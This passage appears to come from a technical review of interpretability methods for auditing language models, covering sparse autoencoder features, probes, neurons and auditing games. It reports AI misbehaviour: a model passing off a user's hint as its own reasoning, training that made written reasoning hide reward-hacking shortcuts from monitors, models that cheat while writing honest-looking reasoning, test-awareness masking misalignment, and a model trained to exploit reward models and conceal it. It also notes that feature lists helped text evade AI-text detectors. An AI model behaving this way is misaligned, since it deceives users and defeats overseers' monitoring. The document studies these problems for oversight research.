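The researchers contrasted this with a problem where the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. It still got 8 when the user suggested a final answer inconsistent with that result, although it sometimes expressed doubt along the way.

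These are a few artificial prompts, and the researchers had a clear idea of what they might find. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because it takes attention patterns as given. But the cosine case shows that features can sometimes reveal unsound reasoning behind steps that look orderly.

Sound reasoning is harder to recognise outside arithmetic. One medical prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper right abdomen. The researchers asked the model which other symptom to check for, and it chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, supported this answer, although the prompt never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead chose decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder problems it had also represented.

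In another case, a man had fatigue, shortness of breath and slightly swollen ankles, and the model chose to ask about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and coronary disease, but few of the listed symptoms clearly supported coronary disease. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. Relevant features and a good answer aren't enough to show that the steps between them were sound.

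### Training can make written reasoning less informative

Training can also reduce how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Google reported a small example when it released Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the model's safety work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details of the example.

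In a training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, that share stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the increase.

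Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, so it didn't take fewer of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the 126, so the number it left out would have risen from about 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported slightly fewer shortcuts. One that searched for words about cheating would have done even worse, because those words became 61% less frequent.

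A model's written reasoning can also mislead even when training doesn't penalise it for revealing cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to cheat on tasks while writing reasoning about how to actually solve them. Training penalised these models for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. They may have kept writing such reasoning because the original model would have written it, so keeping it reduced the penalty.

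### A check that an auditor could run

An auditor can compare the features behind an answer before and after changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the reasons for the answer. The auditor first runs the original prompt, records the answer and all three kinds of confidence, and uses gradients to estimate each feature's contribution to the margin. The auditor then ablates the largest contributors to check whether the estimates are roughly right.

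The next step is to reword the question, reorder the options and remove any hint, one change at a time. The margin must always refer to the same option, even when its letter changes. Features that only select the letter don't belong in the comparison, because they should change when the model has to write a different letter to give the same answer.

If $c_j$ and $c'_j$ are feature $j$'s positive contributions before and after a change, with zero for a feature that contributes nothing, one measure of how much of the explanation survives is

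$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_j \min(c_j, c'_j)}{\sum_j \max(c_j, c'_j)}$$

Suppose features for the relevant fact contribute 1.2 to the margin, features for the user's hint contribute 0.5, and other features contribute 0.3. If removing the hint removes only its own contribution, the overlap is $1.5/2.0 = 0.75$. If the fact had contributed 0.3 and the hint 1.4, the overlap would be $0.6/2.0 = 0.30$. The margin would fall from 2.0 to 0.6, so most of the model's confidence would have come from the hint.

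The auditor also needs to measure the overlap between unrelated questions in the same format, because features that represent questions or short answers will contribute to many of them. An overlap of 0.4 means little if unrelated questions also reach 0.4.

| Change | Expected if the reasoning is sound | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | The same facts contribute by similar amounts | Contributions shift to features for particular words |
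| Reorder the options | The same option wins with a similar margin | The margin depends on the option's position |
| Remove the hint | The answer stays and its confidence falls little | The answer changes or most of the margin disappears |
| Suggest a wrong answer | The answer stays the same | The written steps lead to the suggestion |

Sometimes a model's answer should change when a hint is removed. If a user has measured something the model can't know, the model should use the measurement. In the cosine case, the model was at fault because it presented the user's answer as the result of its own calculation.

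Researchers have tested several parts of this check, but in different models and with different methods. The evidence on hints comes from the two arithmetic prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers changed the suggested answer and, in the cosine case, also suppressed features along the route.

Cho and colleagues tested the effect of rewording on a probe rather than on features. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to questions that weren't in its training data. The Anthropic researchers did compare features, using paragraphs translated into French and Chinese. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. In the middle layers, translations shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did, while features near the start and end of the model depended more on the language. However, this overlap measures only which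 features are active, not whether they contribute to an answer.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested reordering and changes of format most directly. Their edits to selected Gemma 3 features had no more consistent effects than edits to random ones. If this result is common, the check may often find no stable explanation in single features. An auditor could then repeat the comparison with groups of related features, like those in the Anthropic researchers' graphs.

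An answer could pass the check and still be false. A model that had wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital could use the same features in every version of the question and answer "Sydney" each time. The auditor would need an outside source to find the mistake.

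## Would a different dictionary give a different explanation?

The checks described so far change the prompt and keep the dictionary fixed. An auditor can also explain the same answer with a different dictionary. The two explanations should agree if features are parts of the model, but they may differ if features depend on how the SAE was trained. If they differ, the auditor won't know which parts of either explanation describe the model.

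### What changes with the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. The loss has many low points, so the seed affects which one training reaches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart.

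By this standard, the two Llama 3 8B dictionaries mentioned earlier, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two dictionaries with about 33,000 features for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even when the researchers compared dictionaries from nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features are easy to interpret, such as one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in another run had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words.

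Larger dictionaries agreed less with each other, and dictionaries trained for longer agreed more. ReLU dictionaries trained with the older penalty on feature strengths agreed more than TopK ones. The researchers didn't test JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope.

A larger experiment gave a more favourable figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model and dictionaries were smaller than in the Llama test and only the directions had to match.

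Either figure is a problem for an explanation that names individual features. If an explanation names five features, and each independently has a 75% chance of reappearing, all five would reappear only $0.75^5 \approx 24\%$ of the time. With a 30% chance each, all five would reappear about 0.2% of the time.

Important features are probably more stable than this suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also active less often, and their labels more often described fragments of words or punctuation. But unstable features may still matter in an audit, because an audit concerns one answer and some answers depend on details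 such as the format of an option letter.

More training data doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on different amounts of data and concludes that a dictionary can work well even if its features aren't reproducible.

### The same information in different features

Two dictionaries can contain the same information and still have no matching features. Suppose dictionary A has the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, while dictionary B has

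$$\left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac13\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac23\right), \quad \left(\tfrac13, -\tfrac23, \tfrac23\right)$$

In each dictionary, the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. No direction in A has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in B, so at a matching threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries have no directions in common. But each dictionary can represent every activation with three directions.

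The activation $(2,2,1)$ uses all three features in dictionary A, with strengths 2, 2 and 1, but only the first feature in dictionary B, with strength 3. If the difference between the output vectors of the two candidate answers is $(0.3, 0.2, 0.2)$, A's features contribute 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to the margin, and B's single feature contributes 1.2. An auditor would report three causes using A and one using B, but the total contribution would be 1.2 in both cases.

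Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in real dictionaries. Their unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered a similar part of activation space in every run. That part had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so we would expect some of the overlap by chance. Even so, an auditor should compare groups of features as well as single ones.

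### What changes with the size of the dictionary

In a larger dictionary, a broad feature may split into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ordinary text.

A larger dictionary can also combine properties that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square using "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have a feature for every combination of colour and shape, so it needs only one active feature per object. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although the model has no separate direction for "blue square".

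Leask, Bussmann and colleagues gave this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, it is complete, and its features cannot be broken down further. Their experiments tested the last two requirements.

One test of completeness is to add features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, that feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the two dictionaries overlap and the combined one counts the same information twice. This test has been run on GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features and on two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

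In a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller dictionary with 768. One of them was a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. An auditor using the smaller dictionary couldn't have named any of these 657 features as a cause.

The researchers then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first to test whether features break down further. The first SAE had 49,152 features and the second had 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of such parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

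This shows that many features have recognisable parts, but the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts are far from a full account. It also does not show that the model uses the parts separately. A later layer could respond to the whole Einstein direction and to none of its parts.

Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and picking the one that suits the task. In an audit this is risky, because the auditor may pick the size that gives the most appealing explanation. It would be safer to choose the sizes before looking at any explanation and to report the results for all of them.

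### The case for atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that these differences are compatible with a single true set of features. They assume that a model builds each representation from a small number of atomic features, out of a very large total. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold them all still recovers the most common ones. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the $i$-th most common atomic feature is active, a dictionary with $m$ features recovers it when

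$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum adds up the frequencies of all the features ranked below $m$. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks, so rarer features pass the test and the common ones keep passing it.

The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many features in a small dictionary also appear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data share the features that are common in both datasets.
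3. A large enough dictionary contains both broad features and their narrower versions, even if a medium-sized one has lost the broad ones.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in each of the five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.

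A feature for the letter "a" illustrates the third prediction. In a 512-feature dictionary, this feature fired on at least 88% of inputs with each of the prefixes "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, it still fired on every "ah" input, but on only 24% to 39% of inputs with the other prefixes, because narrower features had replaced it there. With 131,072 features, a feature for "a" fired on at least 93% of inputs with each prefix, and the narrower features were also present.

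However, the larger dictionaries could also use more features at once, up to 128 compared with 32 for the smallest. When the researchers raised the limit to 128 for the smaller dictionaries, the broad feature no longer disappeared. A limit on active features may therefore cause much of the splitting. An auditor who picks a very sparse dictionary to get a shorter list could lose the broad feature that explains the answer.

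These results don't contradict the low agreement between seeds, because a small core of common features can be stable while most of a large dictionary changes from run to run. Seventy percent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, which is only 2% of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequent features tended to be the ones that all their seeds shared.

The mathematical guarantee is also fairly weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, making the dictionary 256 times larger, from 512 to 131,072, guarantees the recovery of only about 16 times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

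It's unclear whether the theory applies to Gemma Scope, because Peng and colleagues haven't tested residual streams. Agreement between dictionaries also doesn't show that a model uses a feature. Since SAEs find recurring words even in models with random weights, part of the agreement could come from the text. Running the same tests on an untrained model would help measure how much.

### Using the model's own neurons

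An audit can use MLP neurons instead of dictionary features. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't depend on the seed or size of an SAE, and using all of them leaves no reconstruction error. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so direct logit attribution works for neurons as well as for features.

Early evidence suggested that individual neurons were hard to interpret. Their median interpretability score was 0 in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that newer models and better tools had changed this. Cammarata estimated in October, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. He says the figure depends on how one treats weak activations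 and what counts as one job.

In the November companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. An AI agent wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy. But this test was fairly easy. The passages on which the neuron didn't fire were random text, so a description that gave only the general topic might do well.

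Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows programme, reached similar conclusions that month by looking at what neurons output rather than what activates them. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The texts that activate the neuron look like a random mixture, but its effect is the same each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

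*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compared neurons with trained tools. The neurons needed no labelled examples and detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

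Defenders of dictionaries can reply that neurons give much longer lists. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. Across Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with the 30 to 60 active features in a recommended Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. This comparison somewhat favors dictionaries, because their reconstructions didn't have to keep the loss that low. inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's test left the expert that processes every token untouched. When that expert is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

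An auditor explaining one answer doesn't need all these neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They conclude that MLP neurons give explanations as sparse as those from SAEs. In the earlier comparison of Gemma Scope transcoders with neurons, however, the transcoders did better when only 10 to 100 units were active.

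Neurons also cover only the MLPs. The residual stream has no natural units, so an auditor who wants to describe everything a model represents at one layer still needs a dictionary or a probe. Neurons have to be grouped too, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them.

Larger networks can divide a concept among more specific neurons, much as larger dictionaries split features. In Cammarata's image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. But this matters less for an audit, because the division is part of the model the auditor is studying, not the tool.

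### Repeating the audit with a second dictionary

An auditor can find out how much of an explanation depends on the dictionary by repeating the analysis with another one. For Gemma 2, the obvious choice is a Gemma Scope dictionary of a different size, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed. Two of its dictionaries may therefore agree more than independent ones would. Training a new SAE with a different seed on the one layer that matters would be a stricter test.

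The auditor would use both dictionaries to estimate feature contributions to the margin, then group the features before comparing them. Comparing directions and the tokens on which each group is active is better than comparing labels, because the same information can have different labels in two dictionaries. The auditor would then test the groups by ablation.

Suppose dictionary A gives a "Texas" feature for the Dallas prompt, and dictionary B gives one feature for Texas cities and another for southern states. Ablating A's feature lowers the margin by 1.2, and ablating B's pair lowers it by 1.1. The auditor then ablates both groups together, removing any shared direction only once. If the margin falls by about 1.3, the groups mostly contain the same information, and the claim that a representation of Texas supported "Austin" still holds. If it falls by about 2.3, the groups probably make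 separate contributions, and each dictionary gave only part of the explanation. Effects aren't always additive, so the auditor would need to repeat the test on related prompts.

Running the swap experiment with both dictionaries is another good test. If replacing Texas with California produces "Sacramento" each time, the result doesn't depend on how either dictionary divides the concept. To support a claim that one particular feature caused the answer, the second dictionary must have a closely matching feature with a similar effect.

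If the auditor can train several dictionaries, the features that recur in most of them are a better starting point than the features of any single one. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from such recurring features. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

Two SAEs can still agree and both be wrong, because they are trained with the same kind of sparsity penalty and may both favour surface cues and miss the same parts of the activation. A matching result from the model's own neurons would be more convincing, because they weren't trained with that dictionary penalty.

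## Do features beat simpler detectors when the auditor knows what to look for?

An auditor often knows what to look for, such as whether a request is harmful or whether an answer is likely to be wrong. With enough labelled examples, the auditor can train a probe on the raw activations instead of using sparse autoencoder features. Several groups compared the two approaches in 2025, and the features usually performed worse.

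### How the two detectors differ

A probe on raw activations gives each entry of the activation $x$ a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(v \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training chooses the weights $v$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. A feature detector does the same with the strengths of a small set $S$ of features:

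$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S} v_i f_i(x) + b\Big)$$

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared each feature's average strength on positive and negative training examples and kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences.

An active JumpReLU feature has strength $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, so as long as the same features stay active, the feature detector is a linear probe whose weights combine a few encoder vectors. A probe trained on the raw activations could learn the same weights, along with others that mostly can't be reproduced by a feature detector. Features therefore help only if this restriction prevents training from finding bad solutions.

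There was reason to hope that features would beat simpler detectors. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so an unrestricted probe can usually separate 100 examples perfectly even if their labels are random. A detector that uses one feature has only two numbers to fit, so it is less prone to overfitting, although choosing that feature from a large dictionary can also produce chance matches.

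### Results on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether feature detectors would help someone who already had five standard classifiers. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with feature detectors among the options and once without, and measured its AUROC on separate test data.

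With up to 1,024 training examples, a feature detector had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding feature detectors slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then tried harder conditions.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using features |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain on average |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain on average |
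| Wrong labels | up to 50% of labels flipped | No meaningful gain on average |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with translated or altered text | Often worse than a raw probe |

In one of the shifted tasks, the detector had to recognise the phrase "living room". One feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate this limitation.

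An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for features. It used each feature's highest strength over the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they copied this approach, the share of datasets on which features won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the raw probe access to the whole prompt too:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

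Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $q$ is learned so that the relevant tokens get the most weight. Features beat this stronger baseline on 8.7% of the datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting user prompts that ask for something harmful. They had expected a few features to do better than a raw probe on unfamiliar prompts.

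The researchers used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply) to some of the harmful requests. They made other prompts harmless by asking only for something like the number of words in the request. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

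The raw probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. Detectors with about 20 features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The training text for the 2024 chat dictionaries contained no real replies, so the team trained new dictionaries on replies from the chat model, some from scratch and some starting from the published versions. Each approach closed only about half the gap to the raw probe.

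Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the reconstructed activations. It had access to everything the dictionary captured, so choosing too few features couldn't explain a poor result. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than the raw probe's on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the chance of a random harmful prompt scoring below a random harmless one was about 5%, compared with about 0.1% for the raw probe. With a chat-trained dictionary, the drop was still 0.039. Some of the relevant information was probably in the reconstruction error, although the new probe may also have learned weights that transferred less well.

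The researchers suspect several other problems contributed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and a dictionary may represent misleading cues just as well as the right ones. The raw probe also left almost no room for improvement, so it was hard for features to outperform it in this experiment.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course and still released Gemma Scope 2

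After these results, the Google DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a task on today's models that measures progress on that problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in a set of safety tests, but it had become much better at recognising that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction was the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and SAE features did no better than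 this simpler method.

The team released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month. The team had stopped trying to improve SAEs but still considered them a powerful way to discover things nobody had thought to look for. McDougall and colleagues attribute the release to a surge of research using SAEs to study complex behaviour, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* expresses the hope that others will find the tools useful. The new chat dictionaries follow the team's March recommendation to start from the base versions.

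### Do the usual quality measures predict usefulness?

The team also concluded that it had measured progress badly. For much of 2024, it tried to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active features without knowing what lower error would make possible.

*SAEBench* tests whether such improvements carry over to other uses by comparing more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One measure starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a cue for profession. The researchers set some gender-related features to zero, usually 20, and measure how much more accurately the classifier then identifies profession. An auditor might do the same to remove a cue already known to be wrong.

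Better reconstruction did not reliably make SAEs more useful. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly less well than some rivals, but at the usual numbers of active features they did best on five of the eight measures, including this one. In most other designs, larger dictionaries had better reconstructions and label scores but were worse at isolating a concept in a few features. An auditor who chooses a dictionary only for its low reconstruction error may therefore get a worse detector.

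A better SAE design may not be enough to beat a probe trained on raw activations. Simpler methods outperformed SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on their own datasets, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Can an auditor see which cue a detector uses?

A detector can score well by using the wrong cue. An auditor can't find that cue by reading thousands of probe weights, but a short list of labelled features may reveal it.

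Smith and colleagues found a misleading cue this way in an early version of their data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to be one that responded to question marks. They removed such differences before training either kind of detector, so the raw probe's near-perfect score is partly due to what the features revealed.

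Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A feature that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. But the researchers also found this cue with a raw probe, which responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

A raw probe is therefore easier to interpret than it looks. Features still save work because many already have labels, and they can separate cues that a probe combines into one score. But the labels need checking. One feature identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled as names of researchers and scientific authors.

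Features had a clearer advantage when the training labels were wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels they checked. On the disputed sentences, one feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a detector with 128 features, which did considerably better than the raw probe. This test favours detectors that learned little from the original labels, and all three detectors were about equally accurate on the full set of sentences. The single feature may still help an auditor find mistakes in the labels.

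### Auditable detectors of AI-written text

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Dugan, McDougall and colleagues used features to build a detector whose decisions people can inspect and contest. They recorded each feature's highest strength in a document at four layers of Gemma 2 2B and had a language model label the features. The detector used only features whose labels predicted their strength on 50 documents with a correlation above 0.7.

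The researchers compared three versions of this detector with a copy of Gemma 2 2B that they had fine-tuned to recognise AI text. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Detector | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text (COLING) | Unfamiliar text (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, no features | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Published Gemma Scope features | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Gemma Scope trained further on the task's texts | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
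| Features of the fine-tuned model | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

On familiar text, the feature detectors fall further behind the fine-tuned model when they must wrongly flag very few human texts. If each detector may wrongly flag 5% of human texts, the fine-tuned model catches 98.9% of the AI texts, while the three feature detectors catch 75.5%, 81.4% and 96.7%, in the order of the table.

On unfamiliar text, the feature detectors did at least as well by F1, and sometimes much better. But the fine-tuned model may have overfit its training texts, and the main comparison doesn't include a probe on the raw activations of the original Gemma 2 2B, which might have done just as well. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers built on features match raw probes but don't beat them.

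The features were informative about a second dataset, academic peer reviews, on which every trained detector was nearly perfect. One of the most influential features responds to double colons after bold headings, and was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. The colons are a legitimate sign of AI text if GPT-4o formats its reviews this way everywhere, but if they come from the way someone generated this dataset, the detector will fail elsewhere. An auditor can't tell which is true from the feature list, but would know to check.

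To check the explanations, the researchers had a language model rewrite documents to remove one labelled property at a time. The correlation between a feature's estimated importance and the effect of removing the property was about 0.8 for peer reviews and between 0.41 and 0.62 for general text, so the explanations for general text are less reliable.

The explanations also make cheating easier. When a language model rewrote AI texts using the list of active features, updated over three rounds, 60% to 100% of the texts passed as human. With only a request to make the text sound more human, at most 8.7% passed.

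### Known and unknown concepts

*Position*, the essay mentioned earlier, argues that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at detecting or changing known ones. A concept is known if the researcher can name it before starting, as in "Is this request harmful?", and unknown if the task is to find it, as in "What do the requests that this model refuses have in common?"

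The essay's original 2025 title, which Peng and colleagues use when they cite it, ended with "not to act on known concepts". The 2026 version has a softer title and acknowledges a growing number of positive results for known concepts.

One of its arguments is that features contain less information than the activations they come from. This is true, but a detector that uses features isn't necessarily worse, since discarding irrelevant information can help when examples are scarce.

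A better argument is that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. A detector built on features depends on them every time it runs, but once a feature has led a researcher to a concept, the researcher can label data for that concept directly and no longer needs the feature. The "living room" feature is useless for detecting the phrase in French, but it could still have led a researcher to the concept.

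Most of the evidence on known concepts fits the rule, including the results described earlier on the 113 datasets, harmful requests and probes for correctness. Wu and colleagues, whom the essay cites, tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than SAEs did. But the essay was written to reconcile results like these, so they aren't an independent test of its rule. The later AI-text detectors may be an exception, but they weren't compared with a raw probe, so it's unclear how much the features helped.

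A single audit can also involve both known and unknown concepts. Smith and colleagues knew to look for harmful intent, but they didn't know that question marks would predict the label. An auditor can use features to search the training data for misleading cues like this, then train a raw probe on the corrected data to make the decisions.

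## Do features help find a cause that nobody suspected?

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no labelled examples of the problem, so they can't train a probe to detect it. Sparse autoencoder features should be most useful here, because a dictionary of them includes concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers test this by training a model to have a hidden problem and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it.

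### A model trained to please its grader

In 2025, Anthropic tested this with an auditing game. The audited model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe training the model in two stages. The first used synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The chocolate soup described earlier is one result.

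The auditor has to find the motive behind all these habits, so noticing chocolate in an omelette recipe isn't enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the motive, but not how much the features helped. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that interpretability tools helped auditors win earlier versions of the game, but only by leading them back to the training data.

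In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the game many times. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the target's own training data, including the documents about the Oxford paper, but failed with an SAE trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. An SAE may also miss a concept that is rare in its training text or that the model pieced together from many separate documents.

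The training data alone would probably have been enough to find the cause. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, it did well with only a search tool for the first-stage documents. It often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. It did worse when it could also search the data from later training, because it treated that data as the likely source of the problem and spent most of its time there.

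A search like this can work only if there are incriminating documents to find. Anthropic points out that in a real case such documents might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

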